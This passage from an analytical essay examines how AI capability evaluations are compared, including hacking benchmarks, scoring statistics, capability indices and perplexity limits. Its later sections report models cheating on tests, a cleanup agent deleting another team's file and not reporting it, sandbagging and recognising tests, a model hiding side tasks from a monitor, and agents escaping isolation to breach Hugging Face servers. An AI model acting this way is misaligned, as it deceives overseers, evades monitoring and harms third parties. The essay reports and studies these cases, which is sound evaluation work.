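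The second half is much weaker, because the threshold covers what Anthropic expects as well as what it observes, so Anthropic should not wait for a lagging measure to settle. METR's central estimate was about two, it attributed most of the acceleration to AI, and it saw nothing likely to slow the trend. METR's results also included 1.4 and 1.1, which Anthropic could fairly cite in reply. But OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex High for hacking because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. The evidence that Anthropic's model had crossed the threshold was stronger than that, so Anthropic should have treated it as crossed.

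Concluding that the model had crossed the early warning threshold would not have meant declaring it too dangerous to release, since an early warning is most useful while the risk is still low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's threshold.

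The dispute also shows that the threshold is poorly suited to being assessed at each model release. A system card compares one new model with its predecessors, but the pace of research depends on every model the company uses, including some it never releases. Acceleration measured at release therefore comes mostly from earlier models. Anthropic's rate of progress could have doubled by the time it released Mythos 5.1, even if that model were only slightly better at research than Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledges that its measures of acceleration are only loosely tied to individual releases, which is a good reason to assess this condition on a fixed schedule.

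### What hacking blocks cost in coding scores

Companies judge research ability on versions of a model without the safeguards that block hacking, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1. The public versions can score lower on the same coding tests because the safeguards sometimes mistake harmless coding for hacking.

Users noticed this in July, when Fable 5 returned after the export controls and many thought it had become less capable. An outside benchmarking group found that the model had not changed and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8, according to paddo. In September, Anthropic published scores for both versions of its next model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 tasks in areas such as physics simulation, formal proofs and performance work on graphics chips:

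| Model | Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 60.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 52.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 42.0% |

The 5.1-point gap between Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 amounts to three or four tasks, and it cuts the new model's lead over Opus 5 from 8.6 points to 3.5. The lower score is the one to use when choosing a public model for programming, and the higher one when judging whether the model could automate research.

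Chance could account for part of the gap, because each score has a standard error of about two points, and the difference between them has a standard error of almost three if the errors are independent. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which "earlier, less precise" safeguards intervened, so the blocks in the released product may lower the score less.

The scoring rule also affects how much the safeguards appear to lower scores. On Terminal-Bench, a task can still earn points after Opus 4.8 takes it over. On OSWorld and AutomationBench, which test computer use and office automation, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5 scored zero on any task that triggered the safeguards. Scoring zero overstates the loss for users whose software falls back to another model automatically, but is about right for developers who get a refusal.

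False alarms also complicate comparisons between public models. Fable 5.1 beat Fable 5 by 13.8 points, but it had both a better underlying model and a classifier that interrupted harmless work less often. To separate the two effects, Anthropic would have to run Mythos 5, which has Fable 5's weights without the hacking blocks, on the same 66 tasks.

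## Why scores from different generations are hard to compare

A difference in scores between generations often has several causes, as with Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench. A company may change the tasks, harness, budget or grader between system cards, and any of these changes can move a score even if the model's ability stays the same. Even if the company changes nothing, the test may be too easy to show an improvement or too small to distinguish one from luck.

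### Ceilings that hide gains

MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge from 2020, is an example of a benchmark that became less useful as models improved. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-3 scored 43.9% on it, GPT-4 scored 86.4%, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. Companies have since stopped reporting MMLU scores. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that hasn't memorized the answer key can't score much above 93%. The last few models therefore had far less room to improve than their scores suggested.

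Hacking tests can also have a highest achievable score below 100%. ExploitGym includes flaws that may be impossible to turn into a working attack. Its designers told Epoch AI that only 60–70% of the flaws let an attacker run code, even with standard defences off, so Epoch treats 65% as the maximum score. On that scale, GPT-6 Astra's 42.4% is about two-thirds of what is achievable, and GPT-6 Cyber's 48.5% is about three-quarters. These conversions are rough, because the estimate applies to an earlier version of the benchmark and OpenAI's settings may have differed. Still, ExploitGym may saturate sooner than readers would expect from the raw scores.

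When scores are close to the maximum, a large improvement can also look small. On the Firefox 147 test, Opus 5 wrote a full exploit in 131 of 250 trials, Mythos 5 in 221 and Mythos 5.1 in 245. The success rate rose by 36 percentage points from Opus 5 to Mythos 5 and by 9.6 points from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic calls a small increase. But successes per failure rose from 1.1 to 7.6 to 49, so each step multiplied the odds of success by between six and seven.

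The second multiple is much less certain because Mythos 5.1 failed only five times. If the trials are independent, the multiple's 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.4 to 17. Percentage points show how many more attacks would succeed, while odds are a better guide to how much the model has improved. A harder test would show the improvement directly.

A test that is too hard also hides gains, because a model that scores zero, as Gemini 3 Pro did on Google's v2 set, may still be better than its predecessor.

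### Task sets that change between system cards

OpenAI ran one version of its capture-the-flag tasks on o3 and earlier models and a "refactored" version on GPT-5 and later ones. Epoch AI treats the two as separate benchmarks in its index. If their scores were plotted as a single line, any difference in difficulty between the versions would look like a difference in the models' ability.

CyScenarioBench, Irregular's set of long attacks, shows how large such a difference can be. Anthropic published these average success rates six weeks apart:

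| Model | June 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16.6% | 24.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | not yet released | 33.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 36.7% | 47.0% |

Both older models scored 8 to 10 points higher in July than in June, although neither had a new release. The July run used nine scenarios, and a different selection in June could explain the rise, as could a change in the harness or budget. Opus 5's July score is only 3 points from Mythos 5's June score, but the gap between the two models was 13 points in the July run.

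Epoch AI confirmed with Irregular that scores on this benchmark are comparable between companies, and it records Google's v2 result as a CyScenarioBench score. That assurance helps with broad comparisons, but the shift between June and July is as large as many of the gaps people want to measure.

Companies also drop tasks for practical reasons. Anthropic ran 35 of Cybench's 40 tasks because of limits in its infrastructure, and OpenAI ran 34 of the 40 in CVE-Bench. This does little harm if every model is tested on the same subset, but it becomes a problem when a reader compares a score on the subset with one from the full benchmark.

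### Harnesses and budgets that favour one model

In one of Anthropic's older research tasks, a model must make low-level code run faster. Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speedup in the standard harness, and Mythos Preview achieved a 399-fold speedup. But Opus 4.6 reached 427-fold in an experimental harness. On this task, changing the harness therefore increased the speedup slightly more than changing the model did.

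Mistakes in a harness can have the same effect. While testing Mythos Preview, Anthropic found a bug that limited models to a context window of 200,000 tokens, even those that could use a million. It reran Opus 4.6 and updated the scores. If Anthropic had fixed the bug only for the new model, some of the apparent progress would have come from the fix.

Telling a model to keep trying noticeably raises its score on ExploitBench. Mythos 5.1 completed an average of 11.80 of the 16 steps without such prompts and 12.61 with them. That 0.81 difference is almost as large as the 0.85 gap that Anthropic reported in June between Mythos Preview and Mythos 5.

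The token budget matters more for newer models. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites results from The Last Ones, the AI Security Institute's corporate network range, where performance rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. GPT-4o had only 10 million tokens on that range, but Epoch AI kept its score in an index that otherwise uses 100 million, because GPT-4o had stopped improving well before the limit. That exception is reasonable for a model that gets stuck early, but a 10-million-token limit would seriously understate the ability of a recent model that can work productively for days.

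### Flaws that were public before training ended

Tests built on known flaws tend to favour newer models, because later training data is more likely to include information about the flaws. Mythos 5.1's knowledge cutoff is June 2026, and Mozilla had fixed the Firefox 147 flaws by early April, so the model's training data could have included the patches and perhaps discussions of them. Opus 4.6 found the flaws, so its training data could not have included the patches.

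This bias doesn't average out over many tasks, since it almost always helps the newer model. How much it helps depends on what the test already gives the models. ExploitBench gives every model the patch for each flaw, so remembering where the bug is helps little, but remembering a published exploit could help a lot. Recall of older flaws from training may partly explain why GPT-6 Astra did so much worse on newer ones.

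Sorting the tasks by the date each flaw became public would help separate memory from skill. Suppose a new model beats its predecessor by 20 points on flaws that became public between the two models' training cutoffs, but by only 5 points on flaws from after both. Most of the 20-point lead would then probably come from what the new model had read in training. If the lead were 20 points in both groups, memory would be a poor explanation. A company that knows its models' cutoffs and the disclosure dates can do this without running new tests.

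### Judges that change with the model

On ExploitGym, Anthropic uses each model to judge which of its own exploits used the intended flaw, so a more lenient model can appear more capable. Suppose two equally capable models each capture 300 secrets, but one accepts 70% of its exploits and the other 80%. The first would score 210 and the second 240, an apparent improvement of 14%.

The expert audit of sample runs makes large errors less likely, but reporting how often each model's judgments matched the experts' would be a stronger check. Having one fixed judge grade every model's runs would be better still. This takes much less work than repeating the test, because the judge only has to read the saved transcripts.

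When the grader improves between generations, scores can understate a new model's progress. LinuxArena tests whether a model can carry out a covert side task without a monitoring model noticing. Mythos Preview went unnoticed in 15% of attempts when the monitor was Opus 4.6. Mythos 5.1 faced a stronger monitor, Opus 4.8, and went unnoticed in 22% of attempts without extended thinking and 13.9% with it. Anthropic was right to pair each model with the monitor in use at the time, because it wanted to know whether its oversight had become weaker. But the monitor had improved too, so these figures understate how much better the new model had become at hiding.

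### One benchmark in different units

Anthropic and OpenAI both run ExploitBench, but they report it differently. Anthropic gives three figures:

- the average number of steps completed, out of 16
- the percentage of available steps completed on each flaw across three randomly chosen trials, averaged over all the flaws
- the number of full exploits in 410 runs

OpenAI gives a percentage in which a flaw earns full credit if one of five attempts succeeds.

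Mythos 5.1 averaged 12.61 steps out of 16, or 78.8%, almost the same as the 78.5% OpenAI reported for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two scores aren't directly comparable because Anthropic's average counts every failed attempt, while OpenAI's rule ignores failures once an attempt has succeeded. Mythos 5.1 would probably score higher under OpenAI's rule.

The published average isn't enough to work out how much higher the score would be with five attempts at each flaw. Mythos 5.1 wrote a full exploit in 222 of 410 runs, or 54%. If all the flaws were equally hard, the chance of at least one full exploit in five attempts would be 1 − 0.46⁵, or about 98%. If the model always succeeded on some flaws and never on others, the score would still be 54%. The true figure is between the two, depending on how the successes were spread across the flaws.

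Epoch AI uses yet another scoring rule. It averages the steps completed over all attempts on each flaw, then takes the better of the results with and without prompts to continue. It calculated most models' scores from the individual runs that ExploitBench's designers publish, but had to use averages from the benchmark's website for the released version of Mythos Preview.

### How much of a gap could be chance

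Even in a perfectly matched test, a model's score varies from one set of runs to the next. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. If two models with success rates p₁ and p₂ each take n independent trials, the standard error of the difference between their rates is:

√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

On Firefox 147, Mythos 5.1's rate was 0.980 and Mythos 5's was 0.884, with 250 trials each. The formula gives a standard error of 0.022, so the gap of 0.096 is about 4.3 standard errors. Two equally good models would produce a gap this large about once in 70,000 comparisons.

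The trials may not be independent, however. Anthropic ran five on each of 50 crash categories, and a model that fails once in a category may fail there every time. If all five trials in a category always had the same outcome, the 250 trials would be only as informative as 50 independent trials. The standard error would rise to 0.049, and the gap would be only about 1.9 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in 20 comparisons.

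Between these extremes, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 4ρ, where ρ is the correlation between trials in the same category. With a correlation of 0.25, the gap would be about 3.1 standard errors. Mythos 5.1 was therefore probably better on this test, but how strong the evidence is depends on ρ, which Anthropic doesn't report.

Neither calculation shows how well the result applies to other software. If the newer models relied on the same two bugs as Mythos Preview, the test mostly measures how reliably they exploit those bugs in one JavaScript engine. More trials would measure that reliability more precisely but wouldn't show how well the models exploit other bugs.

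On OSS-Fuzz, Mythos 5.1 reached the top grade on 17 of about 830 entry points, Mythos 5 on 13 and Opus 5 on 4. For rare successes like these, the standard error of the difference is roughly the square root of the two counts added together:

| Comparison | Difference | Standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5 | 17 − 13 = 4 | √30 ≈ 5.5 | 0.7 |
| Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 | 17 − 4 = 13 | √21 ≈ 4.6 | 2.8 |

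More than half the time, two equally good models would differ by at least 4, so the step from 13 to 17 is not evidence of progress by itself. The lead over Opus 5 is much more convincing. But the entry points come from only 228 projects, an average of about 3.6 per project, and successes within a project may be correlated. If the entry points in each project always succeeded or failed together, the ratio of 2.8 would fall to about 1.5.

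### What task-by-task results would add

If companies published the outcome of every trial, outsiders could measure the correlation instead of guessing at it. They could also compare two models on the same tasks, which removes much of the noise from differences in task difficulty.

Mythos 5.1 earned 17 top grades on OSS-Fuzz and Mythos 5 earned 13, but these totals don't show how many targets the two models had in common. If Mythos 5.1 succeeded on all 13 of Mythos 5's targets and on 4 more, the models would differ on only those 4, all in favour of the newer one. Chance would produce a result that one-sided about one time in eight. If the two sets of targets didn't overlap, the models would differ on 30 targets, and chance could easily produce a 17–13 split.

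Detailed results would also help outsiders find tasks that may be impossible because no model ever solves them, and tasks that can be dropped without losing information because every model solves them. Outsiders could also exclude flaws that a model might have read about, or convert one company's scores into another's units. The main objection is that detailed results on unpatched flaws could help attackers. Firefox 147 and ExploitBench avoid this problem because they use flaws that developers have already fixed, and companies could replace the names of other targets with numbers.

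### Placing models that took different tests on one scale

Companies keep replacing tests, so an old and a new model may have few in common. Item response theory, a method from exam statistics for comparing students who sat different papers, offers a way around this. In its standard two-parameter form, it predicts a model's score on a benchmark as:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A computer searches for the values of θ, a and b that best fit all the known scores together.

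Suppose a = 1 for two benchmarks, and an older model scores 50% on the first and 20% on the second. Under the formula, the second benchmark is 1.39 units harder. A newer model takes only the second benchmark and scores 50%. Its ability is therefore 1.39 units above the older model's, and the formula predicts that it would score 80% on the first benchmark.

This requires some models to have informative scores on both tests. Gemini 3 Pro's zero on Google's v2 set shows that v2 is harder than v1, but not by how much.

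Epoch AI uses this approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index, and Anthropic adapted it for an index of its own. Anthropic's version draws on about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few models and tests appear in both collections, so the link between Anthropic's results and everyone else's is weak. The units are arbitrary, and Anthropic fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130. In September, Anthropic published these values:

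| Model | Index | 95% interval | Number of benchmarks, apparently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 161.98 | 158.20 to 169.00 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 160.73 | 157.35 to 167.11 | 64 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 159.46 | 156.30 to 165.46 | 97 |

Up to Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best models gained about 13.6 points a year. At that rate, Mythos 5.1's lead of 2.5 points over Mythos 5 equals about two months of progress, while its interval covers more than nine months. The intervals extend further above the scores than below them, which is consistent with a shortage of hard benchmarks. When a model does well on nearly every benchmark, its results limit how weak it could be more tightly than how strong it could be. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to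 measure.

Anthropic produced the intervals by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. The intervals therefore show how much the result depends on the choice of benchmarks. They are probably too narrow, because any two of these selections share most of their benchmarks. If the index were a simple average, this method would give intervals about half as wide as those from fresh sets of benchmarks.

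Overlapping intervals don't prove the models are equal, because a refit may raise or lower all three together. A better measure would be the gap between two models in each refit. If Mythos 5.1 scored higher than Mythos 5 in 99 of the 100 refits, its lead would be fairly robust despite the overlap. Anthropic's card doesn't give that figure.

Using the general index also means assuming that one number can describe a model's ability. The index ranks Opus 5 slightly above Mythos 5, although Opus 5 wrote 41% fewer exploits on Firefox 147. Anyone who used it to decide on hacking safeguards would have put the two models in the wrong order. Epoch AI's index of hacking benchmarks suits that decision better, though most of its tests measure exploiting flaws much more than finding them.

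Estimates of how quickly models are improving are even more fragile. In April, Anthropic divided the recent slope of its index by the earlier slope to see whether progress had accelerated. The ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on which model marked the start of the recent period. By September, after more releases, Anthropic interpreted Mythos Preview as a one-time jump that raised the trend line without making it steeper.

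### Rerunning old models and writing fresh tasks

Rerunning the older model with the same tasks, harness, budget and grader as the new one removes several of these errors. The July scores on CyScenarioBench are useful for this reason, since Anthropic reported Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 alongside Opus 5. Reruns cost money, and a company can usually rerun only its own models in full. They also don't correct for score ceilings, or for flaws described in the newer model's training data but not in the older model's.

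Testing an older model in the harness it had at release shows what it could do then, but people can now run it in a better one. To find out what a new release would add to attackers' abilities, a company should test the older model in the best harness now available. On the code-speedup task, doing so would have eliminated Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6, unless the better harness also helped Mythos Preview.

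New tasks prevent models from relying on memorised flaws and can leave room for scores to rise, but serious new flaws in a single program are scarce. OpenAI's updated ExploitBench has 20. If each flaw gave one independent success or failure, a score near 40% would have a standard error of about 11 points, so the test could detect only a big improvement. Next year's 20 flaws may also be easier or harder than this year's. To compare scores across the two sets, a company would need to run at least one model on both, using flaws from after that model's training cutoff.

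The two remedies work best together. A company could keep an old test for continuity, add a fresh one, and run the new model and its predecessor on both. If the new model leads only on the old test, the company has reason to suspect that the model's training data included the old flaws. If it leads only on the fresh test, both models probably score too close to the maximum on the old one for a difference to show.

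### A threshold with a fixed budget

Anterola, Ball and colleagues propose the same test for every company. A model would need stronger safeguards once its rate of completing The Last Ones was "distinguishable from zero". Every attempt would use the same harness and get 100 million tokens. The tester would register the number of trials in advance, so nobody could keep running the test until they got the result they wanted.

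The case for a shared rule comes from April 2026, when OpenAI's framework required safeguards for GPT-5.5 but Anthropic's voluntary policy required none for Mythos Preview's hacking ability. GPT-5.5 completed the range in 2 of 10 attempts and the newer snapshot of Mythos Preview in 6, so the proposed rule would have applied to both.

The statistical part of the rule lets a single lucky run decide the outcome, which Anterola and colleagues wanted to prevent. The rule triggers when the lower end of a Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact confidence interval for a success rate, is above zero, and this happens whenever there is at least one success. With 1 success in 10 attempts, for example, the lower end is about 0.25%.

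The registered number of trials then determines how strict the rule is. A model that completes the range 5% of the time has a 40% chance of triggering the rule in 10 attempts and a 79% chance in 30. A company that wanted to avoid the safeguards would register as few trials as possible. Requiring the lower end of the interval to exceed 5% would fix this. A model would then need at least three successes in 10 attempts, so the newer Mythos Preview would have triggered the rule and GPT-5.5 would not. The paper rejects a specific rate because any value is hard to defend, but choosing 10 trials or 30 is just as arbitrary and has a similar effect.

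A fixed test also becomes outdated quickly. The paper is dated 20 July 2026, and by the end of that month GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 had both completed The Last Ones in most of their attempts, so the lowest threshold no longer separates the leading models. For a higher level, the paper suggests CyberGym, which it describes as unsaturated, with a top score of about 20%. However, Mythos Preview had already scored 83% on it in April.

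The 100-million-token limit would also become outdated. If tokens become ten times cheaper, an attacker can buy ten times as many for the same money, while the official test still stops at 100 million. Reporting the success rate at several token budgets, with the cost of each, would keep results comparable over time and show what an attacker could currently afford.

The paper separately estimates how much harm a release might cause by multiplying the number of attacks, their chance of success and the damage from each. The total depends on who can use the model. Under the paper's central assumptions, a trusted access programme would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public-access level to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year. The paper describes these figures as illustrative, and the threshold doesn't depend on them. The approach is still valuable because it includes safeguards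 in the measurement. Two models with the same test score can pose very different risks if one is public and the other is available only to vetted defenders.

### Perplexity as a shared yardstick

In late 2026, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic debated a measure that needs no tasks at all. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Its loss is the average surprise per token, and perplexity expresses the same quantity another way:

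loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens), and perplexity = e^loss

Lower perplexity is better, and a perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict text, and published OpenAI's measurements. He proposed that companies agree on limits based on perplexity and other measures, and not pass a limit until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. The first milestone might be a successor to monitoring a model's written reasoning. He expected further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, but did not know what they would be.

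Perplexity has some advantages over a benchmark. It has no set of questions that a model can eventually answer perfectly, it changes smoothly, and a company can measure it before the later stages of training. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that perplexity has held up well as a measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

But loss, the average surprise per token, is also hard to compare between models that divide text differently. Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's do (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Suppose a passage has a total surprise of 1,000 units for each of two models, but one splits it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300. Their losses are 1.00 and 0.77, and the second looks better only because it splits the text into more tokens. The companies also measured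 loss on different data, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). Measuring surprise per character on a shared, secret text would solve most of these problems.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the proposal and released Anthropic's loss curve, but listed three drawbacks. The most important is that pretraining loss does not reflect the second stage of training, reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, says that GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

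Kaplan's other objections concern how companies would respond. A company could easily change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. Or it could put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of models acting against people's intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

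Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. Among reasoning models with downloadable weights, Epoch AI's index rose 52% as fast at a fixed perplexity as it did for the best such models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If this held for the leading companies, a cap could at most roughly halve the pace of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, especially once a cap pushed companies to look for gains elsewhere.

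These objections rule out perplexity as the only limit, but Pachocki had proposed combining it with other measures. Perplexity is most useful for decisions about hacking safeguards as an early warning. An unusually large drop in loss would give a company reason to prepare harder tests and stronger protections before the model is finished. Perplexity can't replace those tests, since it doesn't show whether the finished model can turn a crash into an exploit.

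Kaplan suggested also tracking a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. To track overall ability, companies would need a common capability index. They could start by running each other's public models on a shared set of private benchmarks, which would make Anthropic's internal results easier to compare with other companies' results.

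## Models that recognise, cheat on or break out of their tests

Even when a company tests a new model and its predecessor on the same tasks, with the same harness and budget, the models' behaviour can make the comparison misleading. A model may raise its score by cheating, or lower it by recognising the test and holding back. It may also act outside the test environment and harm people unconnected to the test. In the summer of 2026, hacking tests by OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) all affected real systems or organisations.

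### Why GPT-5.6 Sol has three time horizons

METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. In June, METR (2026) ran it on GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested in the same harness. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts:

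| Treatment of cheated attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. Sol, for example, extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

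The range is so wide because METR fits a curve to success rates, which fall as tasks get longer, and defines the time horizon as the task length where the curve crosses 50%. If a model honestly completes 80% of one-hour tasks, 60% of four-hour tasks and 40% of 16-hour tasks, the curve crosses 50% at about 8 hours. If the model also cheats its way through another 5%, 10% and 25% of these tasks, counting the cheats as successes gives 85%, 70% and 65%. The curve then stays above 50% for all the task lengths tested. Extending it puts the crossing at about 57 hours, so cheating on 13% of attempts multiplies the estimate by about seven.

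Each rule for scoring cheats has a drawback. Counting them as failures understates the model's ability if it could have solved some of those tasks honestly, and counting them as successes credits it with work it didn't do. Leaving them out removed all of METR's data on several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative for a strong model.

METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It instead used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores from OpenAI to conclude that Sol was not far beyond other leading models. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's post before publication, but METR said the review had not changed its conclusions.

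The usual rule of counting cheating as failure is sensible for measuring programming, but it can hide evidence of hacking ability. A model that breaks into its test environment to find the answer has failed the coding task, but it has also shown some ability to exploit software.

### Cheating on hacking tests

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the Institute's capability evaluations. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives the share of hacking-test runs in which each model tried to cheat. GPT-5.4 did so in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), Sol in 60 (12.6%) and GPT-5.5 in 54 (11.4%). The rates were 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. The models searched for published solutions, attacked systems outside the exercise or looked for answers in the testing software.

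The differences between the three OpenAI models are small enough that they could be due to chance, so Sol didn't stand out from its predecessors in AISI's tests. In METR's tests, however, it had the highest cheating rate of any public model. METR thinks that prompts and the exact wording of a task affect how often a model cheats, so Sol might cheat more or less often in other tests.

AISI checks runs by hand before publishing its scores, which should remove most of the inflation from cheating. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) shows how large that inflation can be without such checks. The security company Dreadnode ran 22 models on 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. With the basic instructions, the models passed 41.5% of tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Cheating inflated some models' scores as much as fivefold and others'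 much less, so the raw scores could easily rank two models in the wrong order.

Telling the models not to cheat only partly helped. The strictest instructions listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. They cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating. Some cheating also shifted from web searches to probing the test's infrastructure, which is potentially more dangerous.

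An earlier audit by NIST, the US standards institute, found far less cheating. Kouremetis puts the figure at 0.3% of Cybench logs. The two audits covered different models and tasks. NIST also warned that its tool could miss cases, so a low rate of detected cheating is reassuring only if the detection method is good.

### Gray Swan's cheating rates

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models from several developers. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, adds several of the figures below:

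| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The scenarios are ordinary tasks rather than hacking tests. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one in which an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting it. Gray Swan also counts tampering with the scoring system as cheating.

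This comparison is much fairer than one between system cards because every model is tested on the same private scenarios. But the rates can't be used to correct hacking scores, because a model that rarely cheats when tidying files may cheat more often when it can't write an exploit, especially since hacking tests involve looking for weaknesses.

### Recognising a test and holding back

Deliberate underperformance, often called sandbagging, is more dangerous than cheating for a release decision because it could lead a company to put weak safeguards on a strong model. It is also harder to detect, because cheating usually leaves some trace in the transcript, while a deliberate failure can look like genuine inability.

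There is clear evidence that models recognise tests. In 2025, Anthropic withheld full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios that tempt a model to commit crimes such as blackmail, because the model often wrote that it was in a test. Anthropic assumed that the model also recognised tests without writing that it had. METR also saw Sol reason about its test environment. Neither finding shows that a model lowered its score on a test of ability.

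Testers can look for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, by reading a model's written reasoning. But a transcript from GPT-6 Astra that shows no sign of sandbagging is weaker evidence of full effort than one from Sol, because Astra has more control over what it writes. Claude Mythos 5.1 raises a similar doubt because it sometimes hid side tasks from a monitor. Hiding a task is different from sandbagging, but both depend on the monitor missing what the model is doing.

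Another way to detect it is to ask the model about its behaviour, but the answers can depend on who seems to be watching. Anthropic questioned Claude Mythos 5 about a hacking test in which it had attacked real systems. The model was more likely to acknowledge possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers.

So far, though, the better-documented problem on hacking tests is that models try too hard.

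### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran several models with reduced safeguards on ExploitGym, the benchmark of known flaws, to decide what safeguards they needed. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents got around restrictions meant to keep them separate and offline. They pooled their discoveries and searched other companies' systems, including Hugging Face's, for answers. An internal research model about the size of Sol was mainly responsible, but Sol agents also took part.

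The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, took full control of one and obtained some private data and credentials. Sol agents also copied private test data into a public dataset. Paubox's *OpenAI says its AI agent drove Hugging Face breach* reports that Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or datasets. At OpenAI, agents caused an outage in a shared internal service and gained administrator control of a research cluster. OpenAI said its customers' data was not affected.

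The design of the test contributed to the incident. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. Of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another, 93% came from this group. Agents rarely gave up, and some tried riskier methods the longer they worked. Impossible tasks can therefore make a test more dangerous, as well as lowering the highest achievable score.

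Most of the agents had already cheated to get the secret string they needed. They kept going because they had read that ExploitGym also checks whether an exploit used the intended flaw. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this, so the attack on Hugging Face didn't improve their scores, and the grader would have accepted a string obtained by cheating. If OpenAI used the same grader for the ExploitGym scores it later published for Sol and Astra, those scores are hard to interpret without a count of cheated runs.

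Training may have encouraged the behaviour. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents increasingly probed their environment during one training run when their tools were missing or broken, and that some received rewards after using unintended methods. An OpenAI team had noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not understand why this mattered.

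OpenAI then isolated its test environments more strictly and required monitoring of written reasoning whenever models at least as capable as Sol use tools in training or tests. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false. OpenAI also began training models to stop or ask for help when a task is broken, which addresses the cause more directly than better isolation does. It calculated that the new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, which is encouraging, although OpenAI already knew what to look for when it ran this check.

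### Claude's actions on real systems

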